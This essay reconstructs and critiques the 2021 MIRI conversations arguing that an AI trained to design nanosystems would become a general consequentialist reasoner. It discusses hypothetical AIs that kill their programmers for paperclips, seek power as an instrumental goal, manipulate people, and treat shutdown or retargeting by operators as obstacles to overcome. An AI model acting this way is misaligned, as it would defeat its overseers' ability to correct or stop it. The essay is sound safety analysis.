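# The argument that strong engineering design requires general consequentialist reasoning

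## The 2021 conversations and the argument in five premises

The argument that strong engineering design requires general consequentialist reasoning belongs to AI safety, the field that studies how advanced AI systems might do serious harm and how to prevent it. According to the argument, an AI able to invent molecular machines, for example, would come out of training with a method of finding routes to goals in any subject matter, including people and computers. The common hope of building an AI that is superb at one technical task, and harmless because its skill stops there, would therefore probably fail. "Consequentialist" here means selecting outputs because of the outcomes they lead to, and is unrelated to the ethical theory of that name.

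The argument comes from a series of typed conversations in the autumn of 2021. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), held that alignment, the problem of getting an AI to do what its makers intend, is extremely difficult. Richard Ngo, then an AI governance researcher, was more hopeful, or at least less sure. They debated for several hours on 5 September and again on 8 September, in channels MIRI had opened on the chat service Discord, with Nate Soares of MIRI moderating. On 14 September they argued over how well an abstraction like consequentialism applies to a messy world, and in a later session they discussed what inventing nanotechnology would take. Rohin Shah, who wrote a digest of research called the Alignment Newsletter, joined at the end. On 6 and 7 November, he and Yudkowsky discussed Shah's draft summary of the debate and then their own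 differences (*Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*). Shah (2022) published the finished summary in January.

These conversations are lightly edited chat logs, and no one in them lays out the argument in order from premises to conclusion. Yudkowsky came with hypotheses about where Ngo would get stuck, and Ngo with questions. Yudkowsky later conceded that this mismatch makes some of his early replies look evasive.

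### Why nanosystems came up

Nanotechnology entered the debate through Yudkowsky's claim about what humanity would need to survive AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system with at least the breadth of human ability). In the opening minutes of the first session, he and Ngo were discussing which AIs are hard to align. Yudkowsky predicted that once somebody could build AGI and scale it to dangerous levels, only a few actors would have it for, at best, three months to two years. After that, too many people would have code that would destroy the world if anyone scaled it up. Humanity would survive only if one of the early actors used the interval to stop all the others. Yudkowsky called an act that powerful a pivotal act. He reasoned that it must be beyond unaided human power, since otherwise people could do it now, and he knew of no pivotal act that people could carry out unaided.

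Yudkowsky's stock example was to build self-replicating nanosystems, engineered machines on the scale of molecules, that work in the open air, and to use them only to "melt all GPUs", the chips on which developers train large AI models. In his scenarios, the first nanosystems come from designed proteins, which a laboratory could make from an emailed DNA sequence. He took his picture of the end result from Eric Drexler's book *Nanosystems*, though he allowed that Drexler had probably got a lot of the details wrong. Whether such machines are physically feasible is disputed.

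Yudkowsky used the example of melting GPUs to convey roughly how powerful and shocking a pivotal act would be. It also let him assure anyone who was outraged that he had no plan to do it. He said that releasing machines into the full complexity of the world would require getting far too many details right, and that other acts would be easier to align. He did not name the act he had in mind, saying only that it too was politically unacceptable.

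Ngo's first candidate for a pivotal act was an AI that makes progress on alignment faster than people can. Yudkowsky thought this was more dangerous than using an AI to engineer nanosystems, which he already considered lethally dangerous. An AI that does alignment research would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. The argument about design therefore also matters for alignment research. If even an AI trained for molecular engineering becomes a general reasoner, one that does alignment research is unlikely to be the safe alternative.

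Ngo also suggested acts that depend on politics, such as monitoring AI projects well enough for the United States and China to work jointly without fear of a secret race, or demonstrating the danger convincingly enough that leaders slow development. Yudkowsky answered that such monitoring was either politically unrealistic or too weak to last, and that sufficiently compelling persuasion amounts to superhuman manipulation, which is about the worst domain in which to attempt alignment. Ngo accepted the frame of pivotal acts for the sake of discussion, but remarked that it assumes doom from the start. This was a fair point, because someone who thinks that moderate help from AI and ordinary statecraft could be enough to avert catastrophe may accept everything that follows about design and still not share the pessimism.

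### Search, training and shared means

Yudkowsky's most abstract description of what he thought dangerous was a search for states that score high when passed through a result function and then a scoring function. If *x* is a candidate output, *f(x)* is what would happen if someone used it, and *s* is a score on outcomes, the task is to find an *x* for which *s(f(x))* is high. In the GPU example, *x* might be a set of protein sequences, *f* all the chemistry, machinery and weather that determine their effects, and *s* a score that rises as more GPUs melt and falls as more of anything else does. Nobody knows *f* exactly, so in practice a system has to score predictions of the result. Search here means any process that picks, from many possible outputs, one whose predicted result scores high, whether or not it works through candidates one at a time.

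Developers build systems of this kind by gradient descent. A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers in it, its parameters. Developers run the network on examples and compute a loss, a single figure that grows as the outputs get worse. Calculus gives the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, and the procedure moves every parameter a small step downhill:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

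Here θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for the vector of slopes and η for the step size. The computer repeats this update many times. Nobody chooses the internal method by which the network achieves its low loss; the procedure keeps whatever patterns lowered the loss, roughly in the order that small steps reach them. This is why the phrase "by default" matters so much in the conversations. It refers to what current training methods would produce first without special effort, as opposed to what somebody could build in principle.

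Yudkowsky sorted the patterns that training finds into deep and shallow. He regarded GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as an enormous store of memorised shallow patterns. He agreed with Ngo that one can check for shallowness by giving a system a case mildly outside its training data and seeing whether it fails. Deep problem solving continues to work on unfamiliar problems. He suspected that adding more layers to GPT-3 would not produce deep problem solving, though he said in the later session that GPT-3 had given him some real evidence of AI advancing faster than he expected.

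The remaining idea is instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals favour the same means. A system that keeps running and gains resources can get more of almost anything, so a strong search for ways to achieve almost any goal will tend to find plans that involve surviving and gaining power. Yudkowsky liked to illustrate this with an imaginary machine that maximises paperclips. He told Ngo it is a fact about reality that killing the programmers would lead to more paperclips, and that this doesn't depend on anything peculiar about the machine.

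### The premises

With these terms in hand, one can assemble the argument as follows.

1. A decisive design is a plan selected because it leads to a narrow outcome.
2. Finding such a plan takes deep problem solving.
3. The first trained systems with that ability will have it in a general form, usable on people and on the systems themselves as well as on molecules.
4. The ability is dangerous even if the system only writes designs and humans do the building.
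5. Dividing the work among narrower systems or smaller steps either falls short of the design or rebuilds the general reasoner.

The conclusion is that a project that uses training methods much like current ones to seek a decisive design will by default get a system that is dangerous in general.

This is a reconstruction, and Yudkowsky would object to calling it his main argument. In a preface to the published transcripts, he asked readers not to summarise them by saying what his "MAIN idea" or primary argument was. He explained that what he says in a conversation depends on where the other person is stuck, and he asked readers to write "Eliezer replied that" instead of "Eliezer's main reply is". When Shah's draft referred to Yudkowsky's "main argument", Yudkowsky told him by email that these were answers customised for Ngo's questions, and Shah's published version says "his argument in this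 dialogue". Yudkowsky also commented that he had spent little time talking about consequentialism until people started arguing. Refuting the five premises would therefore not refute his whole outlook. He had other reasons for expecting alignment to fail, including that a training process can optimise hard for one thing and produce a mind that pursues another, as natural selection did with humans.

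The transcripts support some of the premises more fully than others. The claim about selection is stated most fully, in notes Soares wrote between Ngo and Yudkowsky's sessions. Soares argued that saving the world appears to take a long sequence of clever actions that force history into a narrow band of outcomes, because if a short sequence of dumb actions were enough, people could just get started. He also argued that a plan that succeeds in many circumstances must include ways to correct its course, and that these keep it on target whatever the target is.

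The best source on the need for depth is the later session in which Ngo and Yudkowsky went through the steps of inventing nanotechnology. Yudkowsky doubted that humanity would find a way to invent it through shallow thinking alone before finding deep AGI, but he did not treat the question as closed. Go had turned out to need less depth than many people thought, while shallow techniques had struggled with the last fraction of difficult cases in driving, and he expected more surprises of both sorts. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, did not change his view, because it has no machinery for inventing new concepts.

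In the same session, Yudkowsky posed the premise about generality as two questions. If a system is powerful enough to work across unfamiliar domains with few examples to learn from, what would keep it from finding out that there are people around? And "Why is it not noticing itself?" He expected it to notice because, as he had told Ngo in September, hard problems contain many subproblems, and a training process finds overlapping patterns that serve all of them more easily than a separate solution to each. This is plausible but little more than a sketch, and Yudkowsky knew it. He said repeatedly that he could not convey the underlying theory by talking, that people would need something like homework exercises to see it, and that he had not worked out what the exercises were. Ngo found this unsatisfactory. In remarks quoted at the start of the exchange between Shah and Yudkowsky, he asked for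 impressive advance predictions in place of the missing explanation, since without either he could not tell a crisp concept from an evocative metaphor. Much of the argument depends on this premise, and a reader who lacks Yudkowsky's intuition has reason to wait for evidence.

The premise about systems that only write designs answered an objection that Soares attributed to future readers, that describing a workable plan is surely different from executing it. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought the difference was small because a single line of outer code turns the planner into a system that acts, and because it makes no obvious difference to safety whether the system sends a DNA sequence to the laboratory itself or a human retypes it into an email.

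Dividing the work gets the least discussion in the transcripts. Ngo predicted that people would find increasingly clever ways to get more out of narrow systems, for example by training one to make up for a shortage of simulations. Yudkowsky replied that a civilisation without enough samples to train its AI on a problem also lacks the samples to train an AI that generates them. He added that if training on scientific papers ever did yield credible hypotheses about nanotechnology, the system would probably no longer be shallow enough to be safe. The fifth premise extends these remarks into a general reply to two developed alternatives, Drexler's division of labour among bounded services and Paul Christiano's division of a task into small supervised steps. Neither proposal was discussed in depth in the September talks, and the extension was added in the reconstruction.

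All five premises are about ability. The argument for catastrophe needs a further step, that the ability will serve a harmful end. Shah included this step in his version, arguing that developers select systems for doing impressive things, that this selection does not constrain the goals of the resulting plans, and that most goals share subgoals, such as survival and seeking power, that would lead to extinction. He also disagreed with Yudkowsky about this step. He declared himself in "violent agreement" that high-impact plans require consequentialist reasoning and that people will eventually build systems that produce such plans. But he gave a non-trivial probability to the reasoning being aimed, without much alignment effort, at a goal good enough to avoid existential catastrophe. He also thought that partial safeguards might keep working up to the level of intelligence a pivotal act needs,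 and he expected heuristics to grow less shallow gradually, while Yudkowsky seemed to expect a sharper change.

Ngo objected to an earlier premise. In the first session, he said that even if deep problem-solving patterns do lead AIs to pursue goals in the world at some level of intelligence, there may be a large gap between that level and the human one, and systems in that gap could do the research that matters. During the third talk between Ngo and Yudkowsky, Soares said a key crux was whether "non-scary cognition" can end the period of acute risk. A reader who indexed the series in Issawiki's *Late 2021 MIRI conversations* also considered this question central and complained, with some justification, that the participants spent too much time on how to argue and too little on their actual disagreement.

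### What is inherent and what holds by default

The word "requires" in the argument's name covers two claims that Yudkowsky kept apart, with some effort, throughout his September talks with Ngo.

The first premise is about the task of planning. Ngo had pointed out that the visual cortex recognises objects without choosing them for their consequences, and he asked why a planning system could not produce plans in the same way. Yudkowsky answered that this was a request for "nonwet water". He argued that a plan is a path through time to a result, so the consequentialism lies in the task and would remain even if the plan came from an outcome pump, an imagined mindless device that emits whatever makes a chosen outcome occur. If he is right, this holds however the system is built.

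Yudkowsky's claim about the worker is a hedged forecast. When he and Ngo summarised each other's views, Ngo wrote that an AI which solves such difficult tasks "will need to be able to" search in a very general way. Yudkowsky corrected him, writing, "Very very little is universally necessary over the design space." He said one could in principle build a system that drives red cars and is totally incapable of driving blue ones, but the first driver of red cars that gradient descent finds is liable to drive blue cars too. He also said that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, one could write a superintelligence that believes two plus two is five. He was pessimistic about what people will manage on the first attempt, in the little time they have.

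Yudkowsky enforced the distinction in his edits to Ngo's written summaries. He wanted the search process described as "by default so general" rather than "so general", and he changed "It'll be very hard to" constrain it to "I don't currently see how to". Ngo had also attributed to him the view that no training regime produces a planner that spends nearly all its effort on the problem and almost none on manipulating people. Yudkowsky limited this claim to the regimes that people think of first. Soares thought "you can't" was a reasonable summary of "you don't get it for free, and there isn't time", but he added that the difference is important to anyone who accepts the rest of the argument and has to decide whether to keep trying.

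Yudkowsky described possible exceptions. If a machine-checkable proof of one theorem mildly beyond human reach would save the world, he said, a plausible but uncertain approach would be to build a shallow mind that proves it through sheer breadth of memory and depth of search, without abstracting mathematics as humans do. He thought theorem proving was among the skills that would lead to general danger relatively late. He also described an AI built up from shallow patterns that designs nanosystems without learning enough to grasp "the big picture containing humans" as "among the more plausible advance-specified miracles". His model allowed for this, but he did not expect it and warned against planning on any particular miracle.

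The two claims depend on different evidence. If someone trained a system that could design a decisive nanosystem but could not plan about people at all, that would refute the forecast about the worker without affecting the claim about the work. Conversely, showing that every effective plan has a consequentialist structure would not establish what else the system that wrote the plan can do. Yudkowsky also holds that a narrow worker would not be safe just because it is narrow, since a powerful design aimed at slightly the wrong result can kill people regardless of what produced it.

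## What "consequentialist" means when it describes a plan

The first premise is that a decisive design is a plan selected because it leads to a narrow outcome. This is a claim about the design rather than whoever produced it. Yudkowsky's remark about nonwet water makes the premise nearly true by definition, since anything properly called a plan would already have this property. That may be an important observation or a play on words, depending on what one means by a plan.

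### Inputs, results and scores

Let X be everything a system could put out: motor signals for an animal, moves for a program that plays Go, DNA sequences for a designer of proteins. Yudkowsky thinks of these as inputs, since they are what goes into the world. Let R be the function that takes an input x to its result, and S the score on results (the *f* and *s* of the previous section). A process is consequentialist about S, in the sense at issue, to the extent that it delivers inputs for which S(R(x)) is high, and delivers them because it is high. The world is uncertain, so R(x) is usually a spread of possible results, and the quantity that matters is the average score:

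E[S(R(x))] = Σ P(r | x) · S(r)

Here r runs over the possible results, and P(r | x) is the probability of r given the input x.

An outcome is "high-scoring" if it scores high compared with what choosing at random would give. Yudkowsky imagined a listener asking about plans that don't lead to high-scoring outcomes, and answered that in that case you "lie on the ground randomly twitching". Anyone who does something else because they prefer where it leads is already choosing by consequences.

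A useful design is hardly ever an accident, as a rough calculation shows. Proteins are chains of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds, so there are 20¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹³⁰, possible chains of 100. Suppose one in 10³⁰ does some desired job. A laboratory that tested a billion random chains every second would take about 30 trillion years, on average, to find one that works. If somebody produces a working chain this year, the process behind it must have had some access to R, whether through theory, simulation, trial and error, or copying from organisms that had themselves undergone selection.

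The definition does not specify the outcome S. Ngo guessed that Yudkowsky would object to training a planner on people's feedback because it might learn to write plans that people rate highly rather than good plans. Yudkowsky replied that a plan chosen so that people will press "approve" is still a route through time to an outcome, in this case approval. If the training went exactly as intended, the plans would lead to the intended outcome, so they would still be consequentialist.

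The process also doesn't have to compare finished candidates. In Ngo and Yudkowsky's second session, Ngo gave the example of writing a poem line by line. He might look only a few words ahead and weigh a couple of possibilities, yet the whole poem comes out highly optimised. He wondered whether this was search at all, or closer to control, as when a footballer dribbles a ball down the field and adjusts at every touch. Yudkowsky, who made the concept broad on purpose, answered that planning is one way to succeed at search, and that the danger comes from the search being strong, whatever its details.

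Nobody can directly observe the "because" in the definition, but Yudkowsky offers an outward sign of it, which is that a system reaches similar ends from different starting points. A human gets food in many different environments, so something in the human must be finding motor signals that end in food. In a later conversation, Yudkowsky told the blogger Scott Alexander that GPT-2, the language model OpenAI released in 2019, was far less consequentialist than a person. This puzzled Alexander, because GPT-2 imitates text very consistently. Yudkowsky replied that an ordinary blender may be very good at blending apples without having that as a goal. A blender would be somewhat consequentialist if it spat out oranges, pushed itself off the counter, burned its way to where the apples were and blended those, and did so in several different houses. The distinction they were discussing is between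 reaching an end despite different circumstances and performing one operation reliably, which a machine can do without that ability.

### Where the selection happens

Yudkowsky agreed with Ngo that the visual cortex recognises patterns, and added that no animal is only a visual cortex. He allowed that parts of the visual system may run small local searches for the hypothesis that best explains what the eye receives. These searches score hypotheses by plausibility, so they are epistemic rather than a form of planning. He also said that a cat's visual cortex is not part of the loop that selects for catching mice, insofar as failing to catch a mouse does not change the cortex.

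Yudkowsky called the cat as a whole a baby consequentialist because it can move its limbs in ways that end with the mouse in its paws, and it succeeds in many different rooms. Yet someone who inspected every neuron for consequentialism might find none. As he described it, a cat that misses a mouse gets small adjustments all over its brain, and next time it looks up the adjusted patterns without any obvious search. The patterns all help the cat catch the mouse because they were selected for that, mostly during its past hunts and, before that, during the lives of its ancestors.

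Evolution has no foresight. Mutations occur, organisms live or die, and genes become common because of their actual results. In *Protein Reinforcement and DNA Consequentialism* (2007), which a reader quoted beneath Ngo and Yudkowsky's transcript, Yudkowsky contrasted this with choosing by imagined results. His example was an experiment with two series of five locked transparent boxes. In each series, every box held the key to the next, but only one series ended in food. Chimpanzees learn to choose the right starting key by working backwards from the food. Yudkowsky knew of no animal outside the primates that could do this. Humans do far more of this kind of reasoning, and he thought this was part of the reason they have spaceships and cats do not.

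The people who write a book of regulations select the actions in advance. Ngo had suggested in the first session that something like deontology, acting by rules of conduct instead of by results, might be a natural way for minds to operate. Yudkowsky asked why, then, a book of regulations is so much more unwieldy than a hunter-gatherer. Regulation writers do not trust an official to reason honestly towards a goal, so they do the reasoning themselves and hand over instructions of the form "if you observe this, do that". To match an intelligent person who looks at the situation, the book would need a rule for every difference that matters. Forty yes-or-no facts that can combine freely make 2⁴⁰ situations, about 1.1 trillion. Real rulebooks are shorter because their writers ignore most facts, and the rules go wrong when an ignored fact matters.

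Ngo accepted this and withdrew his claim in its general form. Jaan Tallinn, an investor who funds work on AI safety, defended the bureaucrats in a comment. He wrote that agents that follow rules are easier to reason about and so easier to trust, and that people willingly accept some loss of competence in return. This is a reason someone might want a rule-bound AI, but Tallinn also conceded Yudkowsky's point that following rules makes results somewhat worse.

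Yudkowsky asked people to picture the mindless outcome pump as a malfunctioning time machine whose outputs lead to more paperclips. The idea came from an unpublished story he wrote in 2002 or 2003 about time travel in a self-consistent universe. Everything between the beginning and the end of the loop must lead to somebody going back and starting it. In the story, the loop killed the people who had built the time machine, because they would not have let it run so long if they had lived, but nobody had to want them dead. Yudkowsky said that human intelligence and biological evolution had not been enough to give him the general notion of optimisation, and that he grasped it with this third example. The selection comes from the physics, which permits only histories that end in the required outcome.

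A paperclip pump would be more powerful than any superintelligence. It could in effect buy the winning ticket in a lottery randomized by physical noise, whereas a superintelligence would have to rig the draw. Yudkowsky used the pump to stop people from imagining clever machines with convenient blind spots. If we can see how the pump would get a certain number of paperclips, a strong general intelligence will get at least as many by that route or a better one. The pump has no beliefs, but it will kill the programmers if that leads to more paperclips.

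The pump in this illustration has the true function R built in, but any real designer works with a model of R and chooses an x that scores well on it. If the model covers chemistry but leaves out people, the search can't favour a molecule for disposing of the programmers, because the model doesn't include that effect. The molecule it chooses may still poison them, but by accident rather than as a means. Whether a real search finds the facts that the pump exploits therefore depends on what its model covers, which the definition of a plan doesn't specify.

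Because one word covers cats, genes and time machines, it is open to Ngo's complaint that Yudkowsky's claims "defer too much to one very high-level abstraction". Yudkowsky answered that failing to understand an abstraction could feel like this from the inside. That reply didn't help Ngo, who therefore wanted the concept to prove useful in advance predictions. Still, the cases fall into two quite different kinds. A cat or a rulebook relies on selection that has already happened, so it does well where the present resembles the past. A system that scores imagined results when it acts can also deal with things that have never happened. Designers of a new kind of machine have no past successes to copy whole, so some of the selection has to be among predicted results.

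Such a system can still be narrow. Yudkowsky told Alexander that programs like AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go player, are more consequentialist than humans are most of the time, because so much of what they do is tree search, or looking ahead through possible moves and replies. AlphaGo is still only "relatively narrowly consequentialist". A brute-force searcher on an impossibly fast computer could play Go equally well and would be a purer consequentialist over the same board. On this account, AlphaGo is a weak consequentialist mostly because the domain it reasons about is so limited. This is an important concession, because a search can be very strong by the S(R(x)) definition and harmless in practice when R contains only a Go board and stones.

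### Plans that survive obstacles

In notes written on 12 September, Soares condensed one of Yudkowsky's points to "The consequentialism is in the plan, not the cognition". His example was a plan for gaining wealth and acclaim by founding and running a start-up in Silicon Valley. Such a plan would very likely fail. One that succeeded virtually every time anybody carried it out would have to contain very general instructions for recognising and responding to competition, which might include superhumanly good methods for analysing competitors' psychology and exploiting their weaknesses. Soares argued that this plan would be frightening even if nothing like an agent had written it.

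His reason was the plan's need for course corrections. In a long undertaking, most of the reliability comes from these corrections, as an example with invented figures illustrates. Suppose a plan has 50 steps, each with a 10 per cent chance of a mishap that would ruin the rest. If the plan has no way to respond, it succeeds with probability 0.9⁵⁰, about half of one per cent. If it includes a procedure that notices and repairs nine out of ten mishaps, the chance of ruin at each step falls to 1 per cent, and the plan succeeds with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 per cent.

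A plan doesn't have to list all these corrections in advance. Soares noted that an AI that watches events and replans as it goes has an easier task, because it only has to deal with the difficulties that actually begin to arise. He counted such an AI as a plan in the relevant sense, along with a loop in which people and an AI re-evaluate together. To the extent that either works, it keeps events heading toward a target, and Soares worried that the target could be anything.

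Yudkowsky compared a plan whose parts support one another to a laser, in which the photons all go the same way although no internal mechanism enforces this at every point. He called this property coherence, and also saw it in a cat that crosses a room without tripping over itself and in a long arithmetical argument whose many separate thoughts end in a statement that is still true and still about numbers. Soares expected no such coherence from GPT-3. He wrote that if someone forced a large language model of that time to produce a detailed plan for saving the world, the plan would ignore circumstances, call for impossible actions and include steps that work against one another. A plan that does cohere, or "lases" in his word, can steer history into a narrow band of outcomes.

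Soares used the image of a beam to explain why a strong plan is hard to keep under control. A beam that has to hit a small, distant target needs ways to refocus in fog and get back on course after hitting mirrors. People who shut the AI down are like the fog, and people who adjust it to plan for something else are like people putting up mirrors. We would want the plan to overcome every disturbance except these. Yudkowsky commented "GOOD ANALOGY", and added that people at a workshop had spent several days on designs for a system that lets its operators switch it off, and had found a flaw in every design. The analogy explains why a strong plan would not automatically include tolerance of human interference. It does not prove that nobody can add that tolerance, and it applies fully only to plans that have to steer through interference.

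### Oranges for apples

Soares's starkest example of an incoherent plan is to trade 5 oranges for 2 apples, then trade the 2 apples for 4 oranges, and repeat. Each round loses one orange. Someone who starts with 20 oranges has 4 left after sixteen rounds, too few to trade again, and the trading partner has gained 16 oranges without giving anything in return.

No fixed values for the fruit can justify both trades. If an apple is worth *a* and an orange *o*, the first trade is worth making only if 2*a* > 5*o*, and the second only if 4*o* > 2*a*. Both can hold only if 4*o* > 5*o*, which is impossible if oranges are worth anything. Soares concluded more generally that a plan chains actions together successfully "precisely insofar as" it is consequentialist. He compared this to forming a picture of a maze. The picture may omit distant corridors or include an extra wall for political reasons, but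 it is accurate only to the extent that the process that produced it responds to where the walls are.

"Precisely" is too strong. Whether waste ruins a plan depends on how much slack the plan has. If the holder of 20 oranges needs only 4 at the end, the 16 foolish rounds do no damage, and someone who checked only whether the plan succeeded would never notice them. Large organisations achieve a good deal even while their departments work against one another. The lesson is more convincing for a target as narrow as the one Soares had in mind, which would leave little slack. He said he was making sure Ngo understood the shape of the argument more than arguing for it. He also allowed that someone who really knew what they were doing could design a mind whose plans always go wrong along one chosen axis.

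### What a coherence theorem proves

Yudkowsky and Soares both pointed to mathematics at this stage. Soares wrote of a wide variety of theorems that link a lack of clumsiness with coherence, and Yudkowsky of a dozen mathematical spotlights all pointing at utility. The best-known result is due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with a probability for each. According to the theorem, one can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences between lotteries satisfy four axioms:

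- Completeness: of any two lotteries X and Y, the agent holds X at least as good as Y, or Y at least as good as X.
- Transitivity: if it holds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then it holds X at least as good as Z.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then it finds some mixture of X and Z exactly as good as Y.
- Independence: mixing X and Y in equal proportion with the same third lottery does not change which of them it prefers.

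Representing the agent in this way means finding a function *u* on outcomes such that the agent considers X at least as good as Y exactly when Σ pᵢ·u(oᵢ) ≥ Σ qᵢ·u(oᵢ), where pᵢ and qᵢ are the probabilities that X and Y give to outcome oᵢ. The theorem therefore starts with an agent that already has preferences and assigns numbers to outcomes to match them. It doesn't specify what the outcomes are or show that an agent loses out by breaking an axiom. Showing that requires a separate argument like the orange-and-apple one, in which an agent loses out because its preferences are intransitive.

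Thornley (2023) pointed out this gap in *There are no coherence theorems*. He observed that writers on AI safety had claimed for about fifteen years that there are theorems stating that any agent that cannot be represented as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better for the agent in some respect and worse in none. Thornley examined the theorems that people cite, including von Neumann and Morgenstern's, and found that none of them states that result.

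An agent with incomplete preferences can avoid a losing series of trades even though no single utility function represents its preferences. Suppose an agent prefers A+ to A, where A+ is A with a little extra, but has no preference between B and either of them. This lack of preference isn't indifference, because an agent indifferent between B and both A+ and A would, by transitivity, also be indifferent between A+ and A. If the agent trades A+ for B and then B for A, it ends up worse off than it began. It can avoid this loss by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already given up.

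A critic in the discussion under *There are no coherence theorems* objected that the same reasoning would imply that there are no voting impossibility theorems, since Kenneth Arrow's result also rests on assumptions that need not hold everywhere. People who work on voting would be right to find that claim annoying. The reply was that there are no coherence theorems in the sense earlier authors had given the term. Much of this is a disagreement about a title. *Let's look for coherence theorems* was more useful because it stated the underlying claim precisely, proved it false in general, and asked which variations might still hold. Thornley has the stronger case about what the theorems state, but this doesn't affect the example of the loop of oranges and apples, which doesn't depend on a theorem.

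Shah had raised a different objection in 2018, three years before he took part in the conversations. For any behaviour, one can write down a utility function that the behaviour maximises. Let *h* be everything that has happened so far and *a* the system's next action. Set U(h, a) = 1 if *a* is what the system would in fact do after *h*, and 0 otherwise. The system then earns the highest possible score at every step. The construction works for a robot that only twitches and for the man with the oranges, whose utility function now rewards each of his losing trades. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* puts the argument in two premises. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is directed at a goal, so maximising a utility function does not imply having goals. The comment calls this technically sound but argues that it misses an important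 connection between coherence and goals. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* also accepts the logical point that coherence is consistent with any behaviour.

Yudkowsky used random twitching as his picture of what is left when nobody steers by results, whereas Shah's construction makes the twitching robot a perfect maximiser. Both can be right because they are talking about different functions. Shah's U depends on the whole history, including actions, and one can write it down only after learning what the system does. The S in S(R(x)) depends only on results, and somebody fixes it beforehand. If S is the number of oranges at the end, the man who trades himself down from 20 to 4 is failing. Requiring S to be about results therefore gives the definition at the head of this section content that the theorem lacks. No coherence theorem establishes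 that an AI will have preferences of that sort.

The most promising reply drops the claim of logical necessity. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, takes "goal-directed" to mean consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely, and argues that coherence arguments imply a pressure in that direction even though they do not prove that a system will get there. Yudkowsky made a similar argument to Ngo. He said that to the extent that training punishes a system for trades that leave it with less than it started with, it trains all the small pieces to be locally coherent, and the whole comes to resemble, imperfectly, something that maximises utility. People can test this claim about training. The pressure should be strong where developers grade a system on final results and waste lowers the grade. It should be weaker where they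 train a system to imitate text, since accurately imitating a muddled writer means reproducing the confusion. Grace lists Ngo as agreeing with Shah in this dispute, and Drexler as having made a related argument.

The first premise does not depend on any of this. When somebody asks for a machine that does a certain job, the request itself fixes S in terms of results. Thornley's and Shah's objections apply to the later inference that, because the plans are coherent, the system has preferences of its own.

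### Is a blueprint a plan?

For example, the input *x* could be an engineering drawing for a bearing. R then gives what happens when a workshop makes the bearing and a machine runs on it, and S might be the number of hours before the bearing fails. An engineer who picks the drawing whose bearing is predicted to last longest selects *x* for its consequences. In this weak sense, every successful design is consequentialist, and so is the working protein chain.

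Soares's start-up plan is consequentialist in a stronger sense, because it includes the means to correct course and bring about its outcome despite obstacles. The drawing has very little of this. Its tolerances and safety margins allow for variation in the steel and the load, but the load doesn't adapt to exploit the bearing's weak point. A governor on a steam engine does make corrections, but only to keep the speed near one value. An antibiotic is harder to design because bacteria evolve resistance to it. Bacteria don't plan, but a good designer still has to think several steps ahead of them. The most extreme case is a design that people will want to defeat, since they can hide from it, outlaw it or build a countermeasure.

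The machines that melt GPUs are the extreme case. GPU owners would shield their chips or make new ones, and nobody would be there to steer the machines after their release into the open air, so any corrections the scheme needs must already be built into them. This blueprint would contain a plan in Soares's sense, and the premise is fully true of it, but that is because the blueprint also has to cover deployment.

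A laboratory might instead obtain a more modest product, such as the design of a molecular tool that works in a sealed vessel, and people might then decide what to make with it, whom to tell and how to respond when others object. Soares would still count the whole enterprise, including the people, as a plan, as he did with loops in which humans and an AI replan together. That is fair, but it leaves open how much of the steering is in the design. If people supply all the corrections that concern other people, the strength of the whole plan is not evidence that the design contains any of them.

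A short sequence of actions can be clever, a possibility that Soares also overlooks when he argues that saving the world takes a long sequence of clever actions. The right string of DNA could be very hard to find but easy to use, since a person would only have to email it to a laboratory and follow a protocol. Nearly all the difficulty would then be in searching for *x*, and hardly any in carrying it out against resistance. It is doubtful that any such design would be decisive, because acts that change what other people can do tend to provoke them. Still, people who hope for a safe design tool have this kind of case in mind, and the argument from course correction does not apply to it.

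The premise is therefore true of every design in a weak sense, which is not alarming because AlphaGo's moves satisfy it too. In the alarming sense, it is true of a pivotal act as a whole, but true of the blueprint only to the extent that the blueprint has to handle deployment. The sense that applies also affects what the designer must know. Choosing the bearing requires a model of R that covers steel and loads, whereas choosing machines that will find and melt every GPU while their owners try to stop them requires a model that covers the owners.

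## What thinking the invention of nanotechnology would take

A designer of nanosystems would first have to find out how such machines could work, because most of the necessary knowledge can't be looked up the way a bearing designer can look up how steel behaves. The second premise is that this takes deep problem solving, which still works when there are no similar past cases to copy. Yudkowsky never defined "deep" precisely, but he came closest when Ngo asked him which mental steps the invention would involve.

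### The inventive steps

In his later session with Ngo, Yudkowsky said that an inventor of nanotechnology would have to discard generalisations that had governed its earlier answers, and even its earlier questions. It would have to invent new ways to represent those questions, work out which ones it needed to ask, and plan how to answer them. It would also have to do this in unfamiliar fields, where training it directly on a billion simulated examples would be too expensive. He deliberately kept this list vague, hoping that it was useless to AI developers but still conveyed something that GPT-3 lacked.

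He gave no examples, but molecular machinery supplies some. An engineer used to steel would have to drop the assumption that a part stays where someone puts it, because at the scale of molecules heat keeps every part jiggling and water strikes it from all sides. A new representation might resemble the diagrams of atoms joined by lines that chemists began to draw in the nineteenth century, which let them count how many compounds could share one formula. Choosing the right question matters because each answer may take months in a laboratory. For example, measuring the strength of a joint is of little use if the two parts never meet.

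Producing examples takes a lot of computation, which is easy to underestimate because the laws that govern atoms are well known. A standard simulation of a protein moves every atom forward in steps of about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds), and at each step the computer has to calculate the forces on thousands of atoms. Some proteins take a millisecond to fold, so simulating one fold takes 10¹² steps, and simulating a billion folds takes 10²¹. By contrast, a game of Go lasts a few hundred moves, and the winner can be determined from the rules.

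Ngo wondered how much of this work needs new concepts. A car has thousands of parts that each do a specific thing, and he thought deep principles had not been crucial to building early engines. Yudkowsky said this was historically untrue. He said steam engines worked only once people understood quantities of heat, and that a mechanic can work without a physics degree only because someone else designed the engine using principles that others had invented earlier.

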